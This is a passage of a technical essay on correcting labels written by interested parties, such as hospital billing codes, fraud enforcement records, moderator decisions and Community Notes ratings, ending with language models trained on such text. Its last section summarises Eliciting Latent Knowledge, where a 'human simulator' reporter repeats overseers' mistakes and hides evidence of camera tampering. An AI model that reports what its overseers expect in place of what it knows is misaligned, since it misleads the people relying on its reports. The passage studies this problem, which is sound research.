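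Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found this pattern in real data from an American emergency department. They trained three models to predict from an ECG whether a patient would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days, using only patients whose arteries doctors had examined with a catheter. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the outcome higher than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The models' AUCs were between 0.74 and 0.77 on catheterised patients. The researchers also checked the models' scores against major cardiac events in the next 30 days for about 66,000 visits in which the patient had neither a catheter nor a stress test. The AUCs for these visits were between 0.38 and 0.48, worse than guessing.

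The choice of target made a large difference. Schubert and colleagues also trained models on patients at a hospital in Chongqing and applied them to the untested Americans. A model for completely blocked arteries, which often show on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.71. A model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.31. Of the tenth of patients with the lowest risk scores from the angina model, 34.3% had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest scores.

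Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that a cardiac event is an imperfect check, since some blockages never cause one and some events have other causes. Some patients may also have gone untested because they were too frail for the procedure, and frail patients would have more events whatever the state of their arteries. That could explain part of the reversal. But the same mechanism produced a reversal in the researchers' simulation, where they knew the truth. Giving more weight to tested patients whose ECGs resembled those of untested patients didn't prevent it. Weighting patients by their true chance of being tested did, but that chance depended on information the model didn't have. A developer who can't obtain that information needs to test some patients whom doctors would have sent home, preferably chosen at random.

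### Fraud that nobody caught

Developers of fraud-detection models usually train them on cases that an authority has pursued and count everyone else as honest. *AuditFraudBench* (2026), for example, draws on enforcement releases from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It keeps only cases with a clearly stated period and a method of manipulation that can be traced to the company's financial reports. This avoids many mistaken labels, but it also restricts the benchmark to frauds that the commission chose to pursue and could describe in detail.

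Many frauds never get that far. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated how many by studying former clients of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, which came under extra scrutiny after the firm collapsed. If those clients had committed fraud about as often as other companies, the extra cases found among them would normally have stayed hidden. Dyck and colleagues conclude that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, and that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in any year. The extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds too, so the undetected share may be even higher.

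Suppose 99 companies in a group have committed fraud and the authorities have caught 33 of them. If the labels come from enforcement records, a model that flags only those 33 gets a perfect score, while a model that correctly flags all 99 and no others appears to have raised 66 false alarms.

Delay causes a similar problem. Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026), in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*, worked with 47,086 annual reports from American companies, about 1% of which turned out to contain misstatements. When a developer would have trained a model, about 40% of the misstatements in the training years had not yet come to light. They therefore treated reports with no known misstatement as unlabelled instead of honest, an approach called positive-unlabelled learning. To compare models, they took the top-ranked reports from each, as many as there were misstatements in the test year.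 With the same kind of neural network, the new approach modestly raised the share of these reports that contained misstatements, from 17.6% to 19.1%. The final labels used for scoring still leave out any misstatement that nobody ever found.

Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes*, had something closer to an independent check. They studied 550 Greek energy firms that the tax authority had prioritised for inspection. Inspectors had confirmed violations at 37. The other 513 were recorded as zero, which could mean either that nobody had inspected the firm or that an inspection had found nothing. They assume that every fraudulent firm has the same chance η of escaping detection, so a firm with probability p of fraud has probability (1 − η)p of a recorded violation. Multiplying every firm's probability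 by the same number changes the estimated amount of fraud but not the ranking of firms. Nobody can tell from the labels alone whether fraud is common and rarely caught or rare and usually caught.

Bourazas and colleagues estimated that about five violations had gone undetected. Before seeing these results, the tax authority had independently reinspected two of the six highest-ranked firms with no recorded violation and found violations at both. These two cases support the ranking, but they can't show how many violations remain further down the list. Inspectors may also be worse at catching some kinds of fraud than others, in which case η would differ between firms. When the researchers simulated this, their 80% intervals for η contained the true value only 2% of the time. Random reinspections of low-ranked firms would measure the missed violations directly and give inspectors a reason to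 be careful.

### Test sets written by the same authors

On held-back records from A, a model that copies A's coding habits scores 100%, while a flawless diagnostician scores 87%. On a properly weighted check sample, the scores are reversed. Only 200 checked charts are enough to detect a 13-point gap, but detecting a gap of one or two points would take many more.

In published evaluations, the recorded labels are often the only ones available. Chen and colleagues compared six coding models on 19,827 admissions, using the codes in the hospital's own records as the correct answers. This scoring would penalize a model for leaving out an unsupported code that the hospital had recorded, or for finding a real condition that the hospital had overlooked. The researchers also simulated human reviewers correcting the models, but again treated the recorded codes as correct. They cite research in which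 professional coders agreed on as few as 60–80% of codes in complex cases, so some of the models' apparent errors are probably reasonable disagreements.

*Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that analyse business data, provides another example with a simulated delivery company. The agent has to review 308 couriers whom the company's risk software had warned but never removed, and deactivate those who steal orders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the software's earlier decisions and confirmed theft cases as labels, built several models, and reached an AUC of 0.932 on later cases it had held back. The company had good grounds for labelling the couriers it caught as thieves, but those it left alone could have been honest or uncaught. The high AUC therefore mostly shows that Astra could predict the old enforcement decisions. Astra called the labels proxies in its own note. Its instructions had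 recommended using this history, so the example doesn't show that it would have chosen these labels unprompted.

### Combining a few checked cases with many predictions

With 200 checked charts, a developer can estimate A's true rate without using the codes, but the estimate will be imprecise. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to make it more precise by adding a model's predictions for a much larger group, without assuming that the predictions are accurate. The method averages those predictions, uses the checked cases to estimate their average error, and subtracts that error from the average.

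Let f(X) be the prediction for a patient with information X, and Y the patient's true state. There are n checked patients and N unchecked ones, whose information is written X̃. The estimate of the true rate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)

The second term is the average error on the checked cases, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier. A 95% confidence interval is

θ̂ ± 1.96 √(σ²(f−Y)/n + σ²(f)/N)

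where σ²(f−Y) is the variance of the errors and σ²(f) the variance of the predictions. When N is large, the width depends mostly on the errors. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name of the difference estimator.

A's codes can serve as the predictions, and they average 31%. In a random check sample, 12% of patients have a false code and 1% have a missing one, so the codes overstate the rate by about 11 points. Subtracting this from 31% gives the true rate of 20%. The false codes widen the interval but don't bias the estimate.

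If the predictions are poor enough, the interval can be wider than one from the checked cases alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the predictions in both terms by a number λ, chosen from the data. Setting λ to 0 ignores the predictions, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. For A's codes, the best value is about 0.6. The next table compares the margins of error for 200 checked charts, with codes or predictions for another 10,000 patients.

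| What the developer uses | 95% margin of error for A's true rate |
|---|---|
| 200 random charts alone | ±5.5 points |
| 200 random charts and A's codes, original method | ±4.8 points |
| 200 random charts and A's codes, with λ | ±4.0 points |
| 100 coded and 100 uncoded charts, weighted | ±3.4 points |
| 200 random charts and a model that is right for 97% of patients, original method | ±2.5 points |

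The weighted sample does well because it draws more heavily on the records whose codes are least reliable. It can also be combined with the prediction-powered correction. Farahat divides the records into groups, samples flagged and unflagged records within each group, and applies the correction to each group separately.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that predictions reduce the number of checked cases required by about R² × 100%, where R² is the squared correlation between the predictions and the truth. For A's codes, R² is about 0.48, so 200 checked charts combined with the codes are equivalent to about 380 checked charts without them, which agrees with the table.

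The guarantee depends on how the developer builds the check sample. The checked patients have to be a random sample of the population, or a sample with known weights, and the model must not have trained on them. The checkers also have to be right. If the senior coder from A did the checking, the method would produce a narrow interval around 26%.

The correction applies to averages, such as A's true rate or a model's accuracy, so it doesn't identify which 120 codes in every 1,000 patients are false. It also goes out of date when the payment rule changes. If A's staff stopped coding the doubtful cases, subtracting 11 points from the new coded rate would make the estimate too low, so the developer would have to draw a new sample.

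## Estimating each author's errors and correcting for them

Subtracting 11 points from Hospital A's coded rate corrects only one average for one period. A developer needs A's error matrix to train a model on A's codes, or to keep using the codes as the number of sick patients changes. The most reliable way to estimate the matrix is with a check sample. Comparing several people's labels for the same charts takes less work because it needs no checked cases, but it assumes that those people make mistakes independently, and people with the same stake often don't.

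### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often each person who records facts about patients gets them wrong when nobody knows the right answer. Their model assumes that each case has one true state, which nobody sees, and that each author has one error matrix. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) spells out two further assumptions, that each author behaves the same way throughout and that authors' errors are independent among cases with the same true state.

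A developer who knew the truth could count each author's errors and fill in the matrices. A developer who knew the matrices could work out the probable truth for each chart. Since they know neither, they start with a guess, such as the share of coders who entered the code on each chart, and use it to make a first estimate of the matrices. They then alternate between two steps:

1. **Estimate the truth from the matrices.** For each possible state k, multiply its prevalence by the probability that each coder would record what they did if k were true: P(k) ∝ πₖ · θ₁(z₁|k) · θ₂(z₂|k) · θ₃(z₃|k). Here πₖ is the prevalence of state k, zₘ is coder m's label, and θₘ is coder m's error matrix. Then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
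2. **Estimate the matrices from the truth.** A coder's detection rate is the sum of the probabilities of illness over the charts they coded, divided by the same sum over all charts. The false-positive rate works the same way with the probabilities of being well. The new prevalence is the average probability of illness.

Suppose three coders err independently, each with A's detection rate of 95% and false-positive rate of 15%, and 20% of patients have the condition. Two of the coders mark the condition as present in a chart, and the third marks it as absent. The probability that a patient is sick and receives these codes is 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0090, and the probability that a patient is well and receives them is 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.0153. The first probability is 37% of the total, so this patient has a 37% chance of having the condition, although a majority vote would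 have produced a "yes". In the second step, the chart counts as 0.37 of a sick patient and 0.63 of a well one. The developer repeats the steps until the numbers stop changing.

It may seem odd that anyone can measure errors without knowing a single right answer. The information comes from the pattern of agreement, and it takes at least three people. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data*, which uses three radiologists as its example, points out that two fallible observers aren't enough to estimate the error rates. Three yes-or-no coders can produce eight patterns of answers, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers, and there are seven unknowns: the prevalence and two error rates for each coder. Two coders supply three numbers for five unknowns. (The developer also has to assume that the coders are right more often than not, since swapping "sick" and "well" throughout would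 fit the data equally well.)

### CLARA at Facebook

Facebook built a system of this kind, called CLARA (Confidence of Labels and Raters), for its content moderators. Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation*. CLARA uses the moderators' decisions about each post, and any scores from machine-learning models, to estimate how common violations are, each moderator's error matrix, the true label of each post, and how the scores are distributed for each kind of post.

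Facebook uses the results to decide whether a post needs another review, and skips it if the decisions so far leave little doubt. In production this saved up to 20% of reviews compared with majority voting. *CLARA* (2020), the full paper, also reports that the system estimates violation rates without bias and copes with changes in the quality of reviewers.

That is a real advance on counting votes, but I would expect the claim about bias to fail if reviewers share a mistake.

 

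Suppose moderators all let a certain kind of insult pass because the people who grade them do. Their agreement would raise CLARA's certainty, and Facebook would order fewer extra reviews of those posts. A classifier's score wouldn't help if the classifier had learned from the same moderators' decisions. Nguyen and colleagues noticed a related problem, that human mistakes often correlate with the difficulty of the post. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) presents their later model, Theodon, which uses classifier scores when estimating each labeller's performance. On public datasets, it improved a standard measure of accuracy by 1–4%.

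### Three coders with the same rule

Suppose three coders at Hospital A read the same 1,000 charts. The table compares the case where their errors are independent with the case where they all follow the same profitable rule. Each coder's error rates are the same in both rows.

| Coders' errors | All three code it | They disagree | None codes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 174 charts | 335 charts | 491 charts |
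| Same rule | 310 charts | 0 charts | 690 charts |

Given the second row, the Dawid–Skene model estimates that all three coders make no errors and that prevalence is 31%, because any error rate above zero would predict some disagreement and the coders never disagree.

Adding a fourth coder with no stake wouldn't fix the model's estimates. If this coder detected 95% of true cases and wrongly coded only 2% of well patients, they would enter the code on about 183 of the 310 charts that the other three coded. The model would treat those three coders' labels as the truth and estimate that the fourth coder misses 41% of cases. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) states the general problem, which is that models of this family define a reliable annotator as one who agrees with the consensus.

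Partly correlated errors also make a panel less informative, even when its members have no stake. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied ten language models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ count as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. This gives about 3.5 for the ten models, which matches the paper's figure, and 1 for A's three coders, whose errors are perfectly correlated. Better voting methods seem to recover little of this loss. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between a real panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve, even with access to the right answers.

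Medical statisticians have faced the same problem when comparing diagnostic tests without a definitive one. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the three-test estimates explicitly and concludes that they have no basis when independence fails. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* concludes instead that wrongly assuming independence biases the estimates but is still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. At A, assuming independence is no better, because both approaches give 31%.

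Developers can fit models that allow for dependence between authors' errors, but they can rarely tell from the labels which kind of dependence is present. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of methods for diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that two common forms are typically very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests, although they lead to substantially different estimates. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* says that analysts should ideally specify the dependence in advance, based on how the tests work. When the labels come from people, the equivalent is to base it on who pays each author and for what.

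### Letting the error rates depend on the stake

The simplest way to use that knowledge is to give each author more than one error matrix. If the provenance columns show which bills would have paid more for the code, the developer can estimate one matrix for those bills and another for the rest. *Split the Labor* (2026) uses a similar structure for a different purpose, estimating Dawid–Skene error rates for groups of cases instead of for individual annotators. Splitting the data leaves fewer cases in each group, so the paper smooths the rates by adding one imaginary error and one imaginary success to each group's counts. A group with no errors in eight cases then gets an error rate of 10%, which is a safer estimate than zero.

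Separate confusion matrices aren't enough if the coders still agree with each other. Suppose A also had patients whose insurer paid nothing extra, and its coders wrongly coded only 3% of the well ones. They would code 21.4% of these patients, compared with 31% of those whose insurer paid extra. A Dawid–Skene model could fit these rates perfectly with no coder errors in either group and a higher rate of illness among the patients whose insurer paid extra.

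The developer needs evidence from outside the model to rule out that explanation, such as similar laboratory results in the two groups. If prevalence is the same in both, payment must account for the 9.6-point difference. As in the nursing-home study, the developer still can't tell from the labels whether the extra codes are false.

*CARE* (2026) models hidden factors that language-model judges share, such as a bias towards long or formal answers. A developer could treat payment as another such factor, and because payment is often on record, the developer may not have to infer it.

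### Comparing authors with opposite stakes

When A's coder enters the code, the patient has the condition 61% of the time. If a second coder at A follows the same rule and agrees, the figure is still 61%. Suppose instead that the chart's second reader is an insurer's reviewer who is reluctant to approve codes, and who accepts 70% of true ones and only 2% of false ones, whether or not A's coder has entered them. Of A's 310 coded patients, the reviewer would accept 133 who have the condition and two or three who don't. The probability that a coded patient has the condition therefore rises to 98% if the reviewer accepts the code and falls to 33% if the reviewer rejects it.

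If the hospital overstates the rate and the insurer understates it, the true rate lies between their figures. This reviewer would find the condition in 15.6% of all A's patients, so the true rate would be between that and the hospital's 31%. The two sides can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same slanted note.

Community Notes applies a version of this idea to millions of ratings. On X, formerly Twitter, users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. People have a stake in which notes appear, since a note can embarrass their political side or its opponents. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the scoring system in *Birdwatch*, which takes its title from the program's earlier name. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

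r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

The constant μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and iᵤ is how generous this rater is. The factors fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the system learns from the ratings without data on anyone's politics. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's score is iₙ, its helpfulness beyond what generosity and viewpoint explain.

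The system chooses the numbers that best fit the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept (μ, iᵤ and iₙ) but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint factor. This fivefold difference makes the system favor viewpoint over helpfulness as an explanation for support.

For example, suppose many raters at +1 on the scale rate a note 0.5 higher than their usual generosity predicts. Either fₙ or iₙ could explain this, and the split with the smallest penalty puts about 0.42 into fₙ and 0.08 into iₙ. If raters at −1 like the note just as much, viewpoint can't explain the ratings, because a positive fₙ would predict that those raters dislike it. Then iₙ has to account for nearly the whole 0.5. The threshold for publishing a note is 0.40, so the note can pass in the second case but not in the first, however many raters at +1 support it.

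Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested this on random samples of Twitter users. In a December 2021 survey, people who saw notes chosen by this type of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by a supermajority vote, the reduction was 22%. In a later survey of notes from the algorithm selected for use, the reduction was 26%. Republicans rated the algorithm's notes about ten percentage points more helpful than those from the baseline methods, and Democrats rated them about three points more helpful.

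This caution keeps some well-rated notes from being published. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) calculates that the current penalty works like adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. A note whose corrected ratings average 0.5 would need 36 of them to reach a score of 0.40. X publishes only about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Laprevotte found that a third of the unpublished notes that met the main algorithm's other conditions had good enough ratings but too few of them.

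The viewpoint scale is also something that people with a stake can exploit. Laprevotte cites research in which accounts feigned agreement across political lines, and simulations in which a coordinated 5–20% of raters suppressed helpful notes. Goyal and colleagues point out that the penalty places new raters near zero, where they look like neutral judges. Their own version gives more weight to raters whose adjusted ratings track the estimated quality of notes, and it needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the baseline's accuracy on busy notes. (The original system already excluded raters who matched its provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, a form of grading that gives raters a reason to change how they rate.)

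A stake that doesn't follow the viewpoint scale is harder to correct for. If investors in a company come from both political sides and all dislike a note about its accounts, their agreement looks like agreement between opponents. Adding scales could help, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) fits the model with two. Wojcik and colleagues found that a second factor explained little more of the early data, but an interest could strongly affect a few notes while barely changing the overall fit.

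For hospital codes, a developer could replace the learned viewpoint with the known stake, placing A's coders at +1 and the insurer's reviewers at −1. This requires labels from both sides, because with A's coders alone, the penalties would entirely determine how the model separates stake from truth. Even then, the result would measure what both sides accept, so it would undervalue a real condition that insurers routinely dispute.

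### Anchoring the estimates on checked cases

Checking a sample of cases against the truth can help show whether authors agree because they are right or because they share an error. An NIH summary of work by Albert and Dodd reports that knowing the truth for even a small percentage of cases made error estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence between errors.

The developer still has to make sure the checked cases affect the estimates. Suppose A's three coders have all read 10,000 charts, and an independent reader has checked 100 coded and 100 uncoded ones. About 39 of the 100 coded patients do not have the condition. If the developer adds these results to a model that treats the coders as independent, the model has to fit both the results and the thousands of charts on which the three coders never disagreed. Its best fit is a false-positive rate of about 0.6%, with prevalence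 still near 31%.

It is better to treat the three coders as one author and estimate that author's matrix from the checked charts. Of all patients, 31% are coded as having the condition, and 61% of those codes are correct, so 18.9% of all patients have the condition and are coded for it. Of the 69% who aren't coded, 1.4% have the condition, which is about 1% of all patients. The detection rate is therefore 18.9 divided by 19.9, or 95%. The same calculation for patients without the condition gives a false-positive rate of 15%.

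In *A Machine Learning-based Framework towards Assessment of Labelers' Biases*, Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky propose training one model on each labeller's decisions and running all the models on a small, separate set of cases with known answers. After adjusting for errors introduced in training, they use the differences between the models' mistakes to indicate which labellers are more biased. The method doesn't assume that the majority is right, but it does assume that each model has the correct form for its labeller's decisions. It ranks the labellers but doesn't estimate their error matrices.

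### Error and style in clinical coding

All of these methods count a departure from the truth as an error, but clinical coding rules sometimes permit several answers. Shing, Moriarty and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, studied 110 medical notes that two teams had coded separately. On average, 73% of the codes that either team gave a note were used by both. Two clinical coders then reviewed every code and judged 90% of one team's codes and 86% of the other's to be defensible. Removing the codes they judged indefensible raised the average agreement only to 77%.

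The researchers call the remaining difference style, meaning a consistent policy about what to code and how much evidence to require. One team might code only the patient's main complaint, while another codes every illness the note mentions. The researchers described style on ten scales, estimated an average profile for each of five datasets, and gave each profile to a language model as written instructions. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of the model's codes that match the record with the share of recorded codes the model finds. Matching the style raised the score for diagnosis codes by up to 26 points. Four coding methods that had scored between 39 and 49 then all scored between 52 and 56.

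The evidence is weaker for hospital stays, where the matched style lowered the score from 48.8 to 46.1. The researchers had designed their scales for outpatient notes with about two codes each, but the inpatient records averaged more than 14. The two teams also had almost identical average profiles, so the scales don't explain the disagreement that motivated the study.

A developer whose labels come from people with a stake in how events are described should be careful with the word "style". One of the scales runs from the lowest defensible billing level to the highest supportable one, and a hospital could choose its place on that scale to make more money. Shing and colleagues say they don't try to explain what causes style.

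The distinction changes what a developer should correct. If the target is the patient's disease, all 120 of A's extra codes are errors, including any an auditor would accept, whereas only the indefensible ones are errors if the target is a judgement under the coding rules. A Dawid–Skene model can't make this distinction, because a coder who deliberately leaves out minor illnesses produces the same labels as one who overlooks them. The model also has trouble with legitimate disagreement more generally. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied it to two datasets of safety ratings, and it put more than 99% confidence in a single answer for 92% of items in one and 98% in the other.

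### Correcting the rate

Once a developer has settled on a target and has an error matrix for it, correcting the prevalence takes one line. The observed rate consists of detected cases and false positives:

observed rate = detection rate × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Rearranging this gives

prevalence = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

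For A, that is (0.31 − 0.15)/(0.95 − 0.15), or 0.16/0.80, which is 20%. For B, it is (0.156 − 0.02)/(0.70 − 0.02), or 0.136/0.68, which is also 20%.

A random check sample from A already gives an estimate of this year's prevalence, so the formula is most useful for later records. Suppose the true rate at A rises to 30% while the coders' habits stay the same. They will code 39% of patients, and the formula correctly returns 30%. Subtracting the old error of 11 points would give 28%.

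Each author needs a separate matrix. If the developer averaged the two hospitals' error rates and applied the result to both, the estimated combined prevalence would still be 20%, but the estimates would be 30% for A and under 10% for B, a wider gap than in the raw codes.

Uncertainty about the matrix makes the estimated prevalence uncertain too. If the developer puts A's false-positive rate at 12% instead of 15%, the estimate is 23%, and at 18% it is 17%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a language model to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, accounts for this uncertainty by simulation. It repeatedly redraws both the papers and the classifier's error rates, applies the formula each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

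### Correcting the training loss

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels. Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues showed in 2013 how to adjust the loss so that, averaged over the labelling errors, it equals the loss on the true labels. Let ℓ₁ be the loss for a prediction if the patient has the condition and ℓ₀ the loss if they don't. With a miss rate m and a false-positive rate q, the corrected losses are

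coded patient: ((1 − q)ℓ₁ − mℓ₀) / (1 − m − q)

uncoded patient: ((1 − m)ℓ₀ − qℓ₁) / (1 − m − q)

At A, m is 0.05 and q is 0.15, so the divisor is 0.80. The next table gives the results for both hospitals.

| Recorded label | Corrected loss at A | Corrected loss at B |
|---|---|---|
| Condition coded | 1.0625ℓ₁ − 0.0625ℓ₀ | 1.44ℓ₁ − 0.44ℓ₀ |
| Not coded | 1.1875ℓ₀ − 0.1875ℓ₁ | 1.03ℓ₀ − 0.03ℓ₁ |

Suppose a model makes the same prediction for 1,000 patients at A. The 310 coded patients add 329.4ℓ₁ to the total loss and the 690 uncoded ones subtract 129.4ℓ₁, leaving 200ℓ₁. The ℓ₀ terms add up to 800ℓ₀. The training loss is therefore the same as it would be for 200 sick patients and 800 well ones, even though nobody has identified which codes are false.

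The negative terms can make the corrected loss fall without limit. With the usual logarithmic loss, this happens when a model flexible enough to memorise individual patients pushes an uncoded patient's predicted risk towards zero. The developer can avoid this by leaving the loss uncorrected and converting the prediction instead. If the model gives a patient at A a probability p of having the condition, the probability of a code is 0.15 + 0.80p, and the developer fits that number to the codes. At B the conversion is 0.02 + 0.68p. A prediction of 20% becomes 31% at A and 15.6% at B, so one model of the disease can fit both hospitals' records.

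### When one matrix doesn't fit every patient

Both corrections assume that every patient with the same true state has the same chance of a wrong label. Chew and colleagues note that methods for noisy labels often rely on this assumption because researchers poorly understand what causes labelling errors. The assumption probably fails when coders stretch a definition for money.

Suppose half of A's patients are older and half are younger. The coders detect 95% of true cases in both groups, but they wrongly code as cases 30% of the older patients who are well and only 3.3% of the younger patients who are well. The hospital's overall false-positive rate is still 15%.

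| Patients at A | True rate | Coded rate | Rate corrected with the hospital's average matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 30% | 49.5% | 43% |
| Younger | 10% | 12.5% | −3% |

The corrected total is still 20%, so checking the average wouldn't reveal the error. A clinic that used the corrected model would send far too many older patients for tests and hardly any younger ones. The negative rate is a warning that the matrix doesn't fit. Setting it to zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does with impossible values, hides that warning.

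Errors that vary from case to case are worse. Suppose all 120 false codes were given to a group of 200 well patients with a borderline laboratory result, and no sick patient has such a result. Coders enter the code for 60% of this group, and correcting with the average matrix only lowers that to 56%, though the true rate is zero. A model that can see the laboratory result will learn to flag patients in this group, where coders entered the false codes.

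If the relevant groups are known, the developer can estimate a separate matrix for each, but this requires a larger check sample. GLAD, a well-known extension of Dawid–Skene, accounts for difficult cases by moving every coder's accuracy towards chance. That suits coders who are guessing, but not A's coders, who all lean the same way.

### Bounds when nobody has checked anything

Without a check sample, a developer can still work out which prevalences are possible. Suppose they are confident that A detects 95% of cases, because it searches hard, but know only that its false-positive rate is somewhere between 0 and 20%. The correction formula then gives the two ends of the range:

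- With no false positives, prevalence is 0.31/0.95, or about 33%.
- With a false-positive rate of 20%, it is (0.31 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20), or about 15%.

If the developer is also unsure about the detection rate and allows anything from 85% to 100%, the range grows to between 14% and 36%.

A second author can narrow the range. Suppose B detects between 60% and 80% of cases and wrongly codes at most 5% of well patients. B's coded rate of 15.6% then implies a prevalence between 14% and 26%. If the two hospitals treat similar patients, the true rate has to lie in both authors' ranges, which leaves 15% to 26%. The test based on a condition's usual consequences put A's misreporting rate at 40%, so true codes would cover 18.6% of patients, and if A detects 95% of cases, the prevalence would be just under 20%. This figure depends on all of that test's assumptions, so a developer should keep the range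 and use the figure only to judge which part of it is more plausible.

The range is often enough to make a decision. A clinic that would open a screening programme at any prevalence above 10% can go ahead. If it would open one only above 25%, it needs checked charts, and the calculation shows how useful they would be.

### When to drop the labels

Some labels aren't worth correcting. If an author codes the disease for 40% of sick patients and 30% of well ones, the divisor in the formula is only 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the coded rate moves the estimated prevalence by ten percentage points. Such codes contain very little information about the disease. The developer should also stop using labels for training when their errors depend on patient characteristics that nobody can measure, or when different possible error rates would support opposite decisions and nobody can check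 any cases.

Collecting more of the same labels is a poor way to correct for these errors. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, studied methods that choose which cases to label next, including some designed to make a model fairer. When errors in the labels differed between groups, collecting more could make the model more biased. A developer who relied on those labels for comparisons could also misidentify which group the model treated worse, and so choose the wrong model.

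A developer can drop only the unreliable labels. At hospital A, 680 of the 690 uncoded patients don't have the condition, so the blanks are good labels even though the codes are not. The developer could keep the blanks, treat the 310 coded patients as unlabelled, and use the chart-review budget on them. Filling the gap with B's codes instead would be a mistake, although 90% of them are true, because every positive example would then come from B and most of the negative ones from A. The model could score well by learning to recognise the hospital.

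## Training language models on text from interested sources

When a developer trains a language model on Hospital A's notes, the text itself is the label, so there is no separate column of labels to correct or drop. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training then raises the probability of the token the author wrote. A model that has learned A's notes well will list the condition for 31% of patients, in the phrases A's doctors use to support the code, and one that has learned police reports will describe a struggle the way officers do.

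This is fine if the model's job is to draft notes in A's style, but becomes a problem when someone asks it what was wrong with the patient.

### Predicting the author and reporting the event

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difference with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a sequence of actions. People judge the forecast video, and the system chooses actions that lead to videos they like. But a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera also produces a good video. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor has to take the tampering into account, so its internal calculations contain a fact that the video hides. The problem is how to get the system to report this latent knowledge.

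Developers could add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on people's answers about videos simple enough for people to understand. Two very different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" puts the predictor's information into human terms, while the "human simulator" answers as a person watching the video would. If people answered every training question correctly, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, and it isn't obvious which one training would produce. If people made any mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces those mistakes.

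Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because a tie between the direct translator and the simulator is worrying enough. When the labels come from interested authors, the mistakes are the main problem. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer "does this patient have the condition?" using A's codes as the answers. Training would favour a perfect simulator of A's coders, which would match every code, over a perfect direct translator, which would disagree with the wrong ones. Adding more of A's records would strengthen this effect. Removing the wrong codes would make the two fit the data equally well again.

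Independently checked cases can help a model learn to report a patient's actual condition rather than the recorded code, provided they include patients whose codes are wrong. Even then, the model might learn to predict what the checker would say, including the checker's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues consider several richer kinds of training data and argue that none solves the problem in the worst case. But they are worried about plans too complicated for anyone to check, whereas a hospital can usually repeat a blood test.

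The argument also depends on the model having learned to represent the patient's real condition. This is plausible if A's notes include laboratory results or later treatment, because these depend on the real condition and the model has to predict them. If the developer trains only on short summaries that doctors wrote to support a code, the model may not have learned anything more accurate than the summaries.

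### Attaching the source to the text

One possible remedy is to condition on provenance, which means telling the model during training where each document came from, then asking for an answer under a source with no stake. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, developed a procedure that a developer could adapt:

1. Put a header before each document. Gao and colleagues used the website's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org. For clinical notes, it could hold the provenance fields, such as the author's role and the payment rule.
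2. Train the model to predict the document but not the header. In early experiments, training on the header as well slightly reduced performance.
3. Leave the headers out for the last 10% of training, so that the model also works without one.
4. When using the model, begin the prompt with the header of the source whose kind of answer is wanted.

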